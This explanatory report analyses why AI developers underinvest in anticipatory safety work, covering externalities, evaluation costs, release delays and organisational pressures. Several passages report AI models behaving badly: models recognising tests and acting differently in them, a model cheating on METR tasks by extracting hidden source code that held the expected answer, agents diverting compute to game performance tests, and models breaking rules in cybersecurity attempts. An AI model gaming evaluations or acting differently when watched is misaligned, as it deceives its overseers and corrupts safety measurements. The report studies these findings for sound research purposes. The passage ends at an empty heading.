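# Why AI firms underinvest in anticipating risks: cost, shareholders, competition and liability

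## What anticipatory safety work is and why a firm may do too little of it

Anticipatory safety work means identifying, estimating and reducing the risks of an AI system before any harm occurs. Much of it falls to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), because they hold the models and most of the information about them. They also pay for it, while many of the people an accident or misuse would hurt are outsiders. Standard economics predicts that a firm in this position will do less of the work than society would want, even if its founders and staff are careful. It is harder to establish whether AI firms actually fall short, and by how much.

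### What the work consists of

The work usually begins with threat modelling, in which staff map the steps that could lead to a harm. For an attack on a computer network, they might ask who would want to carry it out, which steps those people couldn't manage alone, and which of those steps the model could help with. Meta uses threat modelling to anticipate misuse of its models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that more than 100 experts helped guide. Testers then run capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a weapon. In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people or automated systems play the attacker. Unlike a fixed set of test questions, a red team can change its approach as it learns about the system.

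A safety case uses the results in a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A monitoring plan describes what the company will watch for after release and how it will respond. Many developers set out their overall approach in a safety framework, a published policy on which risks they test for and what they will do at each level of risk. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025.

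Anticipatory safety work at an AI developer involves data scientists, model engineers, auditors, and specialists in fields such as biology or computer security. Executives decide whether to release a model, based partly on the evaluations. Outside testers also take part, often with less access to the model than employees have.

Repairing a fault after an incident differs from anticipating one because the company already knows that the fault exists and has at least some idea of whom it hurt. Before an incident, staff have to search with imperfect tools through possible failures, most of which will never happen. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, and that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them.

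Repairing faults after release often works poorly for general-purpose models, so a firm cannot count on saving money by waiting. One model may underlie products in healthcare, finance and education, so a single fault can spread to all of them, and changing the model disrupts everyone who has built on it. A developer that has released a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download cannot recall the copies.

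### The firm's calculation

A firm that looks only at its own accounts will pay for a piece of foresight when

C < Δp × H × s × d

Here C is the cost of the work, including the cost of any delay to the product. Δp is how much the work reduces the probability of harm, and H is the size of the harm in money. The firm bears a share s of the harm through compensation, fines or lost sales. The discount factor d is a number between 0 and 1 that gets smaller the further in the future the harm is. Society's version of the calculation omits s because society bears the whole harm.

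Suppose a developer can spend $10 million on testing a model and fixing the flaws it finds. Without this work, the model has a 2% chance of causing $5 billion of harm. The tests would catch the dangerous flaw half the time, reducing the chance to 1%. This lowers the expected harm by $50 million, five times the cost of the work, so the work is worth doing for society as a whole. But if the firm bears only a tenth of the harm, it expects to save only $5 million, which is less than the work costs, so it doesn't do it.

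The firm would break even if it expected to bear a fifth of the harm, or $1 billion, in the worst case.

The example has so far ignored delay, which can make the investment unprofitable even for a firm that would bear all of the losses. Suppose the harm would come in twelve years and the firm discounts future losses at 15% a year, as a company with impatient investors might. The $50 million is then worth about $9.3 million today, just under the cost of the investment. At 3% a year, closer to the rate a government might use, it is worth about $35 million.

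The fall in probability, Δp, also depends on whether managers act on what the testers find, because an evaluation prevents nothing by itself. If managers act on only half of the findings, Δp halves.

Nobody knows Δp or H with much confidence, though the reasoning so far treats them as known. Bengio and colleagues note that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours, as mature safety-critical industries often have to do. The errors may also lean towards underestimating risk. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies research on industrial disasters to AI, lists reasons why organisations often do this: they overlook how failures interact, they conceal or fragment information about risk (sometimes because they have an incentive to), and they fail to imagine what could go wrong. A common mistake is to multiply the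 small failure probabilities of separate components and then ignore the tiny result. If four safeguards each fail independently one time in a hundred, all four fail together one time in a hundred million. If one underlying fault can disable all four, the figure could be as high as one in a hundred. A manager who believes the smaller number will think there is almost no risk for safety work to reduce.

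### Harms that stay out of the firm's accounts

In economics, an externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so does not enter the firm's accounts. In the invented case, the externality is the share of the harm that the firm does not bear, which is nine tenths of the $5 billion.

Bengio and colleagues make this central to their account of market failure in AI. They argue that firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Their example is a system that lets people create sexual images of others without consent, where the victims suffer the psychological and social harm. In the calculation, diffuse harm lowers s because when a million people each lose a little, none has much reason to pursue the company. Untraceable harm also lowers s because nobody can show which company caused it, and delay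 lowers d.

The argument rests on little data about AI companies. The works Bengio and colleagues cite in its support include a textbook on the theory of environmental policy, a review of the economics of tobacco regulation, a paper on short-termism in the financial crisis and an economic paper on regulating AI. These support the general mechanism, and the tobacco and finance literature shows that it matters in real industries. However, they do not measure what any AI developer spends on safety or compare that with what it ought to spend. Bengio and colleagues are suitably cautious, writing that companies "may not be sufficiently incentivised". Outsiders would struggle to gather better evidence at present because developers keep much of the information about their development processes and risk assessments private.

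Two theoretical papers from 2026 reach similar conclusions. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI firms capture large private gains without bearing the full social costs of their activities. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that the market rewards speed and undervalues checking what AI systems do, because unverified risk has no price.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) presents a variation in which the problem comes from Δp rather than from a low s. In the model, firms hand computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to a task the owners never wanted, such as gaming a performance test. The more capacity the agents divert across the whole economy, the likelier a loss that hits every firm. Investors price in this loss, but each is too small to change its probability and so takes it as given. Δp therefore looks like zero to a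 single firm, even though all the firms acting together could lower the risk.

Under the model's conditions, a small coordinated cut in AI capacity makes people better off. So can a coordinated shift of spending from capacity to verification, meaning checks that reduce the agents' incentive to divert. Market forces partly limit diversion in Pinter's model, because diversion makes the remaining useful AI work more valuable and so gives the agents some reason to return to it. In a version with two industries, the market can even invest too little in AI capacity in one of them. The model's rough magnitudes come from asking AI models for plausible parameter values, so it offers a mechanism but no estimate of the size of the shortfall.

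In the most extreme case, s may be zero. One anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, commented that a developer could earn trillions of dollars from AI able to automate the economy, yet would never face liability if the same AI caused human extinction. The comment is not a finding of the study, but its reasoning is hard to fault, because no one would be left to bring a claim.

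### Why good intentions do not remove the problem

A structural barrier is a feature of a firm's situation, such as a cost, a legal rule or the presence of rivals, that pushes the firm towards less safety work whatever the people in it intend. The term draws on Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), who objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* to sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse. Both categories focus on the last person in the chain, a careless engineer or a malicious user. They argued that in many situations the level of risk would have been about the same even if that person had behaved differently. They compared such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving.

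Their main example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. More or better engineers might have helped, but they would have worked under the same pressures.

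Google DeepMind also recognises this category. Its technical strategy, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), defines structural risks as harms from interactions among many parties where no single one is at fault, and names incentives and culture as their main drivers. The strategy concentrates on misuse and on AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, partly because different structural risks often need different remedies.

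Intentions still matter, because a chief executive who cares about outsiders can choose to spend the $10 million anyway. But her company then ends up $5 million worse off than if she had not, and it loses money again each time she makes a similar choice. These repeated losses, and the way investors and rivals respond to a company that keeps accepting them, discourage the spending.

### The case that firms have their own reasons to invest

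A firm that sells unsafe products also loses customers, staff and public trust, and it bears those losses itself. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they expect market forces to give firms enough incentive to prevent accidents in many cases, with regulation filling the gaps. Their evidence is the self-driving car industry, where they think safety helped determine how firms fared. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, led on safety and did well commercially. Cruise deployed more aggressively, had worse safety outcomes and was heading for closure in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety.

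Four companies (the fourth is Tesla, whose fate is left open) are a small sample, and market pressure was not the only cause of what happened to them. Cruise fell behind largely because a regulator took away its licence. Scientific American reported that Cruise had no chief safety officer and had put fast development and expansion ahead of safety, while talking about safety in public. The prospect of losing trust had evidently not been enough to change its priorities beforehand. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* is less hopeful, arguing that without regulation and clear standards, companies in this industry will cut corners to reach the market.

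Narayanan and Kapoor concede that market forces have arguably failed in social media, where even researchers dispute what causes the harm to users. After a car crash, people can usually see whose car it was. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. Their view is closer to that of Bengio and colleagues than it first appears, since both hold that a firm's incentive depends on whether anyone can trace the harm to it.

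A firm's position in the supply chain also affects how much it invests in safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, so the agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The supplier may invest too little, because its safety work benefits every agency but it recovers only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates. Frontier developers are in the supplier's position when they sell other businesses access to their models. Tsoy's analysis covers everyday errors, such as bad advice or offensive output, and explicitly excludes catastrophes.

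Firms' private incentives may also favour some kinds of safety work over others. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, identified three such incentives: a good reputation attracts staff and customers, research can help a company comply with regulation, and some safety techniques make the product more useful. They sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Work on learning from human feedback, which also makes chatbots more helpful, made up 39% of the papers, and safety evaluations made up 11%. None studied risks from interactions between AI systems. Paper counts don't measure spending, and companies leave some research unpublished, so this is only weak evidence that firms put more into safety work that also benefits them commercially.

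### Where each barrier enters

In the invented case, the claim that markets are enough means that lost customers, staff and trust, plus any legal penalties, would cost the firm at least $1 billion. Each barrier either raises that threshold or makes it harder to reach.

C consists of staff time, computing power and postponed releases. Competition raises C further, because rivals can win customers during each week of testing. A company's organisation affects both managers' estimate of Δp and the Δp they achieve, since warnings can get lost or be ignored. Investors who want early returns reduce d. Duties to shareholders can discourage directors from counting harm beyond the firm's own share, and some AI companies have adopted unusual legal structures to give directors more freedom to count it.

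Liability (the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused), insurance, fines and reputation all affect s, the share of the harm that the firm bears. H, the size of the harm, is the only term that no barrier changes directly, but a larger H can reduce s. For example, a firm worth $500 million can lose at most that amount, which is 10% of a $5 billion harm but 1% of a $50 billion one.

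## What it costs to anticipate risks: time, staff, computing power and delay

The $10 million that the hypothetical developer spends on testing pays for researchers' time, experiment participants and computing power. If the developer delays the release until the results are in, it also loses sales. Frontier developers publish hardly any of these costs, so the best figures come from outside research groups.

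The best documented case is a trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory skills that someone could misuse to make a virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 39 four-hour sessions from 26 June to 22 August 2025.

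### Choosing the threat and designing the test

Staff first have to decide whose abilities a model might increase. A developer worried about biological weapons could study beginners learning standard techniques or expert teams designing something new. Hong and colleagues chose beginners for their trial. One of the researchers, writing about its lessons in a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expects studies of expert teams to be much harder because experts are hard to recruit and success in novel research is hard to define. Choosing the threat also takes specialists' time. The trial had an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security. Developers publish no figures for the hours their own specialists spend on threat modelling.

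The team then had to turn the threat into something it could measure safely. It chose five tasks: using a pipette accurately, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Couriers mixed the two groups' samples before handing them over, so the assessors could not tell who had used AI.

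The trial took four people's full attention for over a year and cost $1.9 million, according to the METR post. That is about $12,400 per participant. Benchmarks, which are sets of written test questions, can cost as much. The post lists one well-known biology benchmark at $2.9 million and another at an estimated $0.4 million. A developer can rerun a benchmark cheaply on its next model. But biology benchmarks helped to rule out risks only while models scored worse than experts, and models now outperform experts on most of them.

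### Obtaining human baselines

To interpret a test result, testers need to know what people can do without the model. In the trial, the internet-only group provided this baseline. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, for a total of about 22,600 paid hours across both groups. People who never used the AI accounted for roughly half of those hours.

METR measures a model's "time horizon" on software tasks, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, using skilled people to estimate the times. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger suite of 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest, while the older suite had measured times for six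 of its 14 long tasks.

The likely reason is that baselines cost more for longer tasks. Suppose a skilled programmer charges $150 an hour and METR wants three people to attempt each task, since individuals differ. A one-hour task costs $450 and an eight-hour task $3,600. A month-long task (160 hours of work) costs $72,000, and METR has to find three people with the right skills who can spare a month. Anyone who gives up halfway still expects payment but provides no completion time. The hourly fee is invented, but costs would rise with task length at any realistic fee.

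A test with few long tasks gives less precise results. METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. A manager reading that result cannot tell whether the model can handle about three hours of work or about twelve.

The suite also needs upkeep. For the January version, METR revised 53 tasks and removed 15, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring was wrong or a model could easily cheat. Even so, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could already do almost all of its tasks.

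METR had a replacement suite by November, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses it to assess public models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. The human times for these longer tasks are again estimates. METR had to extend its suite twice within a year to keep up with the models.

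### Drawing out the model's full ability

Testers will underestimate what a skilled criminal could do with a model if they use it badly, so they try different instructions and tools, a process called elicitation. The software around the model can change the result by itself. When METR ran five models in two testing environments, two scored significantly higher in one than in the other.

Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training in using LLMs, and the AI group had access to models without the usual safety filters. 40% of that group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model diagnose it. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The trial may therefore understate what more practised users could achieve, and finding out would require longer training or different participants.

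Elicitation also takes work inside the company. METR (2026) reported in June that, for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a version of the model that OpenAI called "railfree" and gave access to the model's raw reasoning. An outside group cannot produce either for itself.

Computing power for a single test is fairly cheap. In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a set of long professional tasks, each with an eight-hour limit. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) lists average costs from about $16 to $54 per task, depending on the model. At $50 an attempt, running each of METR's 228 tasks ten times would cost $114,000. One round would probably cost less, since most of METR's tasks are shorter, but testers repeat the round for each version of the model and each set of tools.

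Developers do not publish what they spend on computing for evaluations. Anthropic's total computing and infrastructure bill was $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). A $10 million testing programme would add about 0.1% to that. Safety teams can still struggle to get computing power because they need the same chips as product teams, and developers' promises to reserve some for them have not solved this problem.

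### Interpreting the result

In the laboratory trial, 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus, against 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily produce. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% against 55%), though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. It also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the team monitored.

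These results could easily mislead a manager who wanted a yes or no. The researchers chose the number of participants expecting 19% of the internet-only group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit a slight hindrance as well as a substantial benefit. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, which ran the trial, claimed only "some confidence" that there was no large effect.

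The study would have needed nearly 900 participants to have a 90% chance of detecting that doubling, according to the formula the team used for planning. That is almost six times as many as took part.

Staff also have to reconcile conflicting test results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave beginners biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with LLMs outperformed both those with only the internet and experts. One explanation for the difference from the laboratory trial is that laboratory work depends on manual skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups in that trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. A developer that ran only the on-screen test would probably have concluded that the danger was greater than the laboratory results suggest.

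Models can also spoil a test by cheating. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected these attempts and whether it counted them as failures. Reviewing these attempts takes skilled staff, and developers publish no figures for the hours their staff spend on this.

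### Having outsiders check it

An outside check can be quick and cost the developer little. To check Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks (METR, 2026). Anthropic paid nothing, so METR and its donors bore the cost. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the summary for GPT-5.6 Sol.

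A deeper check requires more work from the company. In autumn 2026 METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The examination took 11 weeks and drew on internal test scores, data on training and interviews with staff, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is when AI systems help to build better AI systems.) Neither METR nor Anthropic has published how much the staff time cost.

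Anthropic also had trade secrets to protect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. The redactions made the check less valuable to everyone else, who must largely take METR's word for its conclusions.

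### Why careful tests arrive late

While the laboratory trial was running, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1. According to the METR post, four new frontier models appeared in those weeks. Hong and colleagues gave participants access to the new models as they came out, which kept the trial current but meant that the AI being tested kept changing.

They published the results on 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the trial's first session. By then Anthropic had documented Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI had documented GPT-5.3-Codex, neither of which existed during the trial. METR estimated in January that the time horizon of leading models had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, the time horizon would have more than tripled between the start of the trial and the publication of its results.

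The trial's strengths caused much of this delay. People need weeks to learn laboratory techniques, cells take days to grow, and blinded assessment and independent review add more time. According to the METR post, companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Journalists have reported that some companies have cut their testing periods further. If a company ran such a trial before every release, its model would be outdated by the time the results came in.

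### What a month of delay costs

Anthropic's revenue gives a rough idea of how expensive waiting can be. The company's October 2026 share prospectus left run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a year) blank, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), so this estimate uses actual revenue. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Subtracting $16.3 billion for the first half leaves about $16.7 billion for the third quarter, or $5.6 billion a month. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) cites media reports of almost the same quarterly figure.

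Suppose testing delays a new model by a month and this costs Anthropic 5% of the month's revenue. The company would lose about $280 million, enough to pay for almost 150 trials like the one in Massachusetts. If the release waited only for the trial's eight weeks in the laboratory, the loss would be about $510 million, compared with $1.9 million for the trial itself.

The 5% is an assumption, and the size of the loss depends heavily on what happens to the missing sales. If customers buy a month later, Anthropic loses only the return it could have earned on the money during that month. At a discount rate of 15% a year, that is about $3 million, little more than the cost of the trial. If they go to a rival for good, the loss could far exceed $280 million, because Anthropic's customers tend to spend more over time. The Indian Express reported that a group of customers who had spent $100 twelve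 months earlier would now be spending about $900.

The calculation also uses revenue instead of profit. Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. If it saved that proportion on the sales it missed, it would lose about $125 million, but it might save far less because it has booked much of its computing capacity years ahead. Testing delays a release only if nothing else is already holding it up. Staff can test early versions during training, although they have to check that the results still hold for the finished model.

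When a delay sends a customer to a rival's model, the rival gains the sale that the firm loses, so most of the $280 million is transferred between companies. Society's loss is the benefit that users would have had from the better model for a month. Delay can therefore cost the firm much more than it costs society, which discourages careful testing even in a firm that expects to pay for all the harm it causes.

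Anthropic has accepted delay at least once. Its prospectus discloses that it postponed training a powerful new model because of security concerns.

### Why the return on foresight is uncertain

False alarms are expensive because of the delay they cause. In the invented case, the model had a 2% chance of causing the harm, and the tests would catch the dangerous flaw half the time. Suppose the tests also raise an alarm about 5% of safe models. Out of 100 models, the tests would catch one of the two dangerous ones and flag about five safe ones, so about five in six alarms would be false. If each alarm causes a month's delay at $280 million, alarms cost an average of about $16 million per model, more than the $10 million the developer spends on testing. Testing and delay together still cost less than the $50 million of expected harm they prevent, but a firm that bears only a tenth of that harm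 would spend $26 million to save itself $5 million.

It can be hard to tell even afterwards whether an alarm was false. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons. The laboratory trial later suggested that the risk was lower than most experts had thought, but the trial was too small to show that the safeguards were unnecessary, and newer models may be more helpful to beginners. By then the companies had already paid for the safeguards. The METR post estimates that filters for dangerous requests probably took teams of software engineers months to develop, and such filters also block some legitimate scientific questions.

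Testing covers only the threats someone has thought of. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so a model's skill at either would have gone unnoticed. A developer can spend its whole budget on one careful study and still face a kind of accident nobody had considered.

When a test produces useful knowledge, the firm that paid for it gets only part of the benefit. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and people with strong forecasting records to estimate biological risks. Their estimates moved noticeably closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Governments, researchers and every AI developer can use that knowledge for free. If one company had paid the $1.9 million alone, its rivals would have learned as much as it did. It could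 have kept the results secret, but then each rival would have had to repeat the work or go without.

### Whether sharing and automation can lower the cost

Developers can reduce this problem by paying for tests together. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in *Latest from the FMF* that it had helped fund the laboratory trial along with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics. If the three companies whose models the participants used had split the full cost equally, each would have paid about $630,000. Adding another model costs little once the participants and the laboratory are in place.

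The METR post proposes running such trials about twice a year, separately from releases, and using the results to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. This would remove most of the delay, but some models would be on the market for months before a trial covered them. That is acceptable only if the danger in the meantime is low and the developer can still tighten the models' safeguards, which it cannot do after publishing their weights. The post also argues that a shortage of talent is a bigger obstacle than money, especially a shortage of people who can organise a long experiment. Companies could therefore share the cost and still have too few people to run the trials.

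Automation might ease the shortage of people. Software already runs many tests, and METR now uses a free testing system from the UK's AI Security Institute instead of maintaining its own. AI models can also do more of the programming. In April 2026 METR published early results from MirrorCode, a set of long coding tasks. AI agents rebuilt a 16,000-line program, work that would take a person weeks. A model that can do this could probably write much of the code for a new evaluation.

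Deciding what to test has proved harder to automate. In METR's November assessment, METR's staff judged none of the new AI evaluations that models designed to be useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. The evidence is limited, the judges were METR's own staff, and future models may do better. But choosing a threat and interpreting an ambiguous result require the same kind of judgement, so for now automation is likely to save mainly on building and running tests.

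People also have to check the automated work. In the SemiAnalysis tests, the best model completed only 12% of the tasks. Models broke at least one of their rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity attempts. A safety team that used such a model for testing would need to supervise it closely, which would take up some of the time the team had hoped to save.

Automation also speeds up the development of new models. METR's best estimate is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that about 80% of the speed-up came from using its own AI in research. If a company takes six months to develop a model and one month to test it, testing is a seventh of the total time. If AI halves the development time but not the testing time, that share rises to a quarter, and managers have more reason to cut testing.

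## Why preventive work loses out inside a company

Many people in a company make decisions about preventive work, each handling a small piece and each with a deadline or a target to meet. The calculation so far has left this out by treating the company as one person who weighs the cost of foresight against the harm it would prevent. These people can cut preventive work that would have saved the company money, so some of the shortfall would remain even if firms had to pay for every harm they caused.

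### How pressure for output crowds out prevention

Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, asked why companies so often abandon improvement programmes that work. In more than a dozen case studies, in industries such as cars, chemicals and semiconductors, they saw the same feedback loop, which they call the capability trap, in almost every organisation.

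The loop starts when a team misses a target and its managers press for more output. Staff first work longer hours and take fewer breaks. When they can't find any more time that way, they skip maintenance, training and documentation. Output rises immediately, because a machine that misses a service keeps running for a while. Later the neglected machines break down more often, and repairs take up hours that staff had spent on production. The team misses its target again, and the managers press harder.

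A hypothetical example shows when the effects of changing prevention appear. A software team has 1,000 working hours a month and spends 200 on preventing faults, 200 on repairing them and 600 on new features. With 200 hours of prevention, the repair work stays constant. Each 100 hours below that adds 20 hours to the next month's repairs, and each 100 hours above it removes 20. Managers now demand 700 hours of feature work a month and let the team cut prevention to reach it. A second team that starts the same way raises prevention to 250 hours a month.

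| Month | First team: prevention | First team: repairs | First team: features | Second team: repairs | Second team: features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 700 | 200 | 550 |
| 4 | 27 | 273 | 700 | 170 | 580 |
| 8 | 0 | 427 | 573 | 130 | 620 |
| 12 | 0 | 587 | 413 | 90 | 660 |

The first team meets its target for four months by cutting prevention further each month as repairs grow. In the fifth month it has no prevention left to cut. By the end of the year it spends more than half its time on repairs, and the second team produces 60% more features a month. But over the first six months the first team produces 20% more than the second, so its manager would have the better record if they changed jobs then. Even over the full year, the two teams' totals are almost equal.

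Experience may not correct the mistake, because managers cannot see where the extra hours come from. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, a manager needs six more productive hours a week from each worker. Under pressure, workers gain two hours by shortening their breaks and quietly take the other four from training and improvement. The manager sees all six and overestimates the benefit of pressure threefold. When faults appear months later, the manager tends to blame careless staff and press harder.

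Promotions strengthen the habit, because companies reward people who rescue failing projects, and those people later promote others like themselves. Staff also learn to conceal problems. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone hid known defects, hoping a colleague's would come to light first.

Repenning and Sterman built their theory from cases they had chosen, so it explains how the trap works but not how many companies are in it. The theory also applies most directly to faults that come back to the same team as extra work, such as an undocumented test that someone at an AI developer has to rebuild for the next model. Risks of rare catastrophes create no such work beforehand, so a team could stop looking for these risks and, for years, notice only the time it had saved.

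### How operations drift towards the limit of safety

Safety can also erode without anyone deciding to cut it. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) drew on decades of research into industrial accidents to describe how. He pictured work as having three boundaries, beyond which the company fails financially, the workload becomes unacceptable to staff, or the work becomes unsafe.

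Inside this space, people constantly make small changes to how they do their jobs, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for ways to save effort. Both pressures move these changes towards the third boundary, and people may not notice until someone crosses it.

Several layers of protection make the drift harder to see, because breaching one layer has no immediate effect while the others hold. In the earlier example, each of the four safeguards fails one time in a hundred. Suppose four teams each save time by loosening their own safeguard, so that it fails one time in ten. Even if the failures remain independent, the chance that all four fail together rises from one in 100 million to one in 10,000. Each team knows only that its own safeguard has become somewhat less reliable and that three others exist.

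Rasmussen found this pattern in the 1987 ferry capsizing at Zeebrugge. People in separate parts of the business made decisions about loading, passenger numbers, schedules and docking, each trying to run their own part efficiently. None of them could see how the decisions combined. He argued that if the crew had avoided the final error, some other ordinary variation would probably have set off an accident later.

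His examples, which also include Chernobyl and the chemical disaster at Bhopal, are all accidents, so they would not include companies that drifted under similar pressure for years without an accident or corrected themselves in time. The model is therefore more useful for explaining past disasters than for predicting which company will have the next one.

### What staff at technology companies report

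The first interview studies of AI companies mostly concerned "responsible AI", a term that covers fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). Most said their employers acted only under outside pressure, above all from disastrous press coverage. Eleven volunteered to do responsible AI work on top of their official jobs, and some of them struggled to get credit for it in performance reviews. To win support, some interviewees asked in meetings what would happen if the investigative news organisation ProPublica found out about a problem.

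*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mainly with current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Their coworkers were usually friendly and said they wanted to help, but product managers controlled the time and money and resisted changes that might delay a launch. Product teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when changes were most disruptive. Frequent reorganisations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, also broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on.

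The same intern had to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it. He never saw anyone produce such evidence. The company knew the cost of acting, C, and required staff to prove the benefit before it would spend anything. Because Δp and H are so uncertain, a company that follows this rule will reject many precautions worth taking.

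Staff who raised concerns also put their careers at risk. One man left the company where he had started the ethics work because he expected that, if something went wrong, he would have to act as a whistleblower without protection. People with such experiences may have been especially willing to talk to Ali and colleagues, who contacted more than 150 people. But many of those who declined cited confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the sample may lack some of the worst cases.

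University researchers neglect foresight too, even though they have no products to launch. For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American universities, nine of whom worked mainly in AI or related areas. All 20 considered it important to anticipate the unintended consequences of their research, but none did so proactively. Eighteen had already seen their work have such consequences. They lacked a formal method, and academic careers reward fast publication. Removing the profit motive would therefore not be enough to make people anticipate consequences.

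These interviews predate much of the current industry, and more recent research describes some progress. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of industry staff published up to August 2025. It finds that awareness has grown, the work has become more professional, and companies make more use of guidelines and software tools, but staff still often lack training and support from their organisations. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of this kind, so they know the field well but are not detached from it.

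The research has two large gaps. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two included controlled experiments. Interviews show what staff see as obstacles, but they cannot measure how much more preventive work a company would do without them. Little of the research covers frontier developers, either. For example, the companies in Ali and colleagues' study each had about 6,000 employees or more, which rules out OpenAI and Anthropic as they were in 2022.

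### The computing power OpenAI promised its safety team

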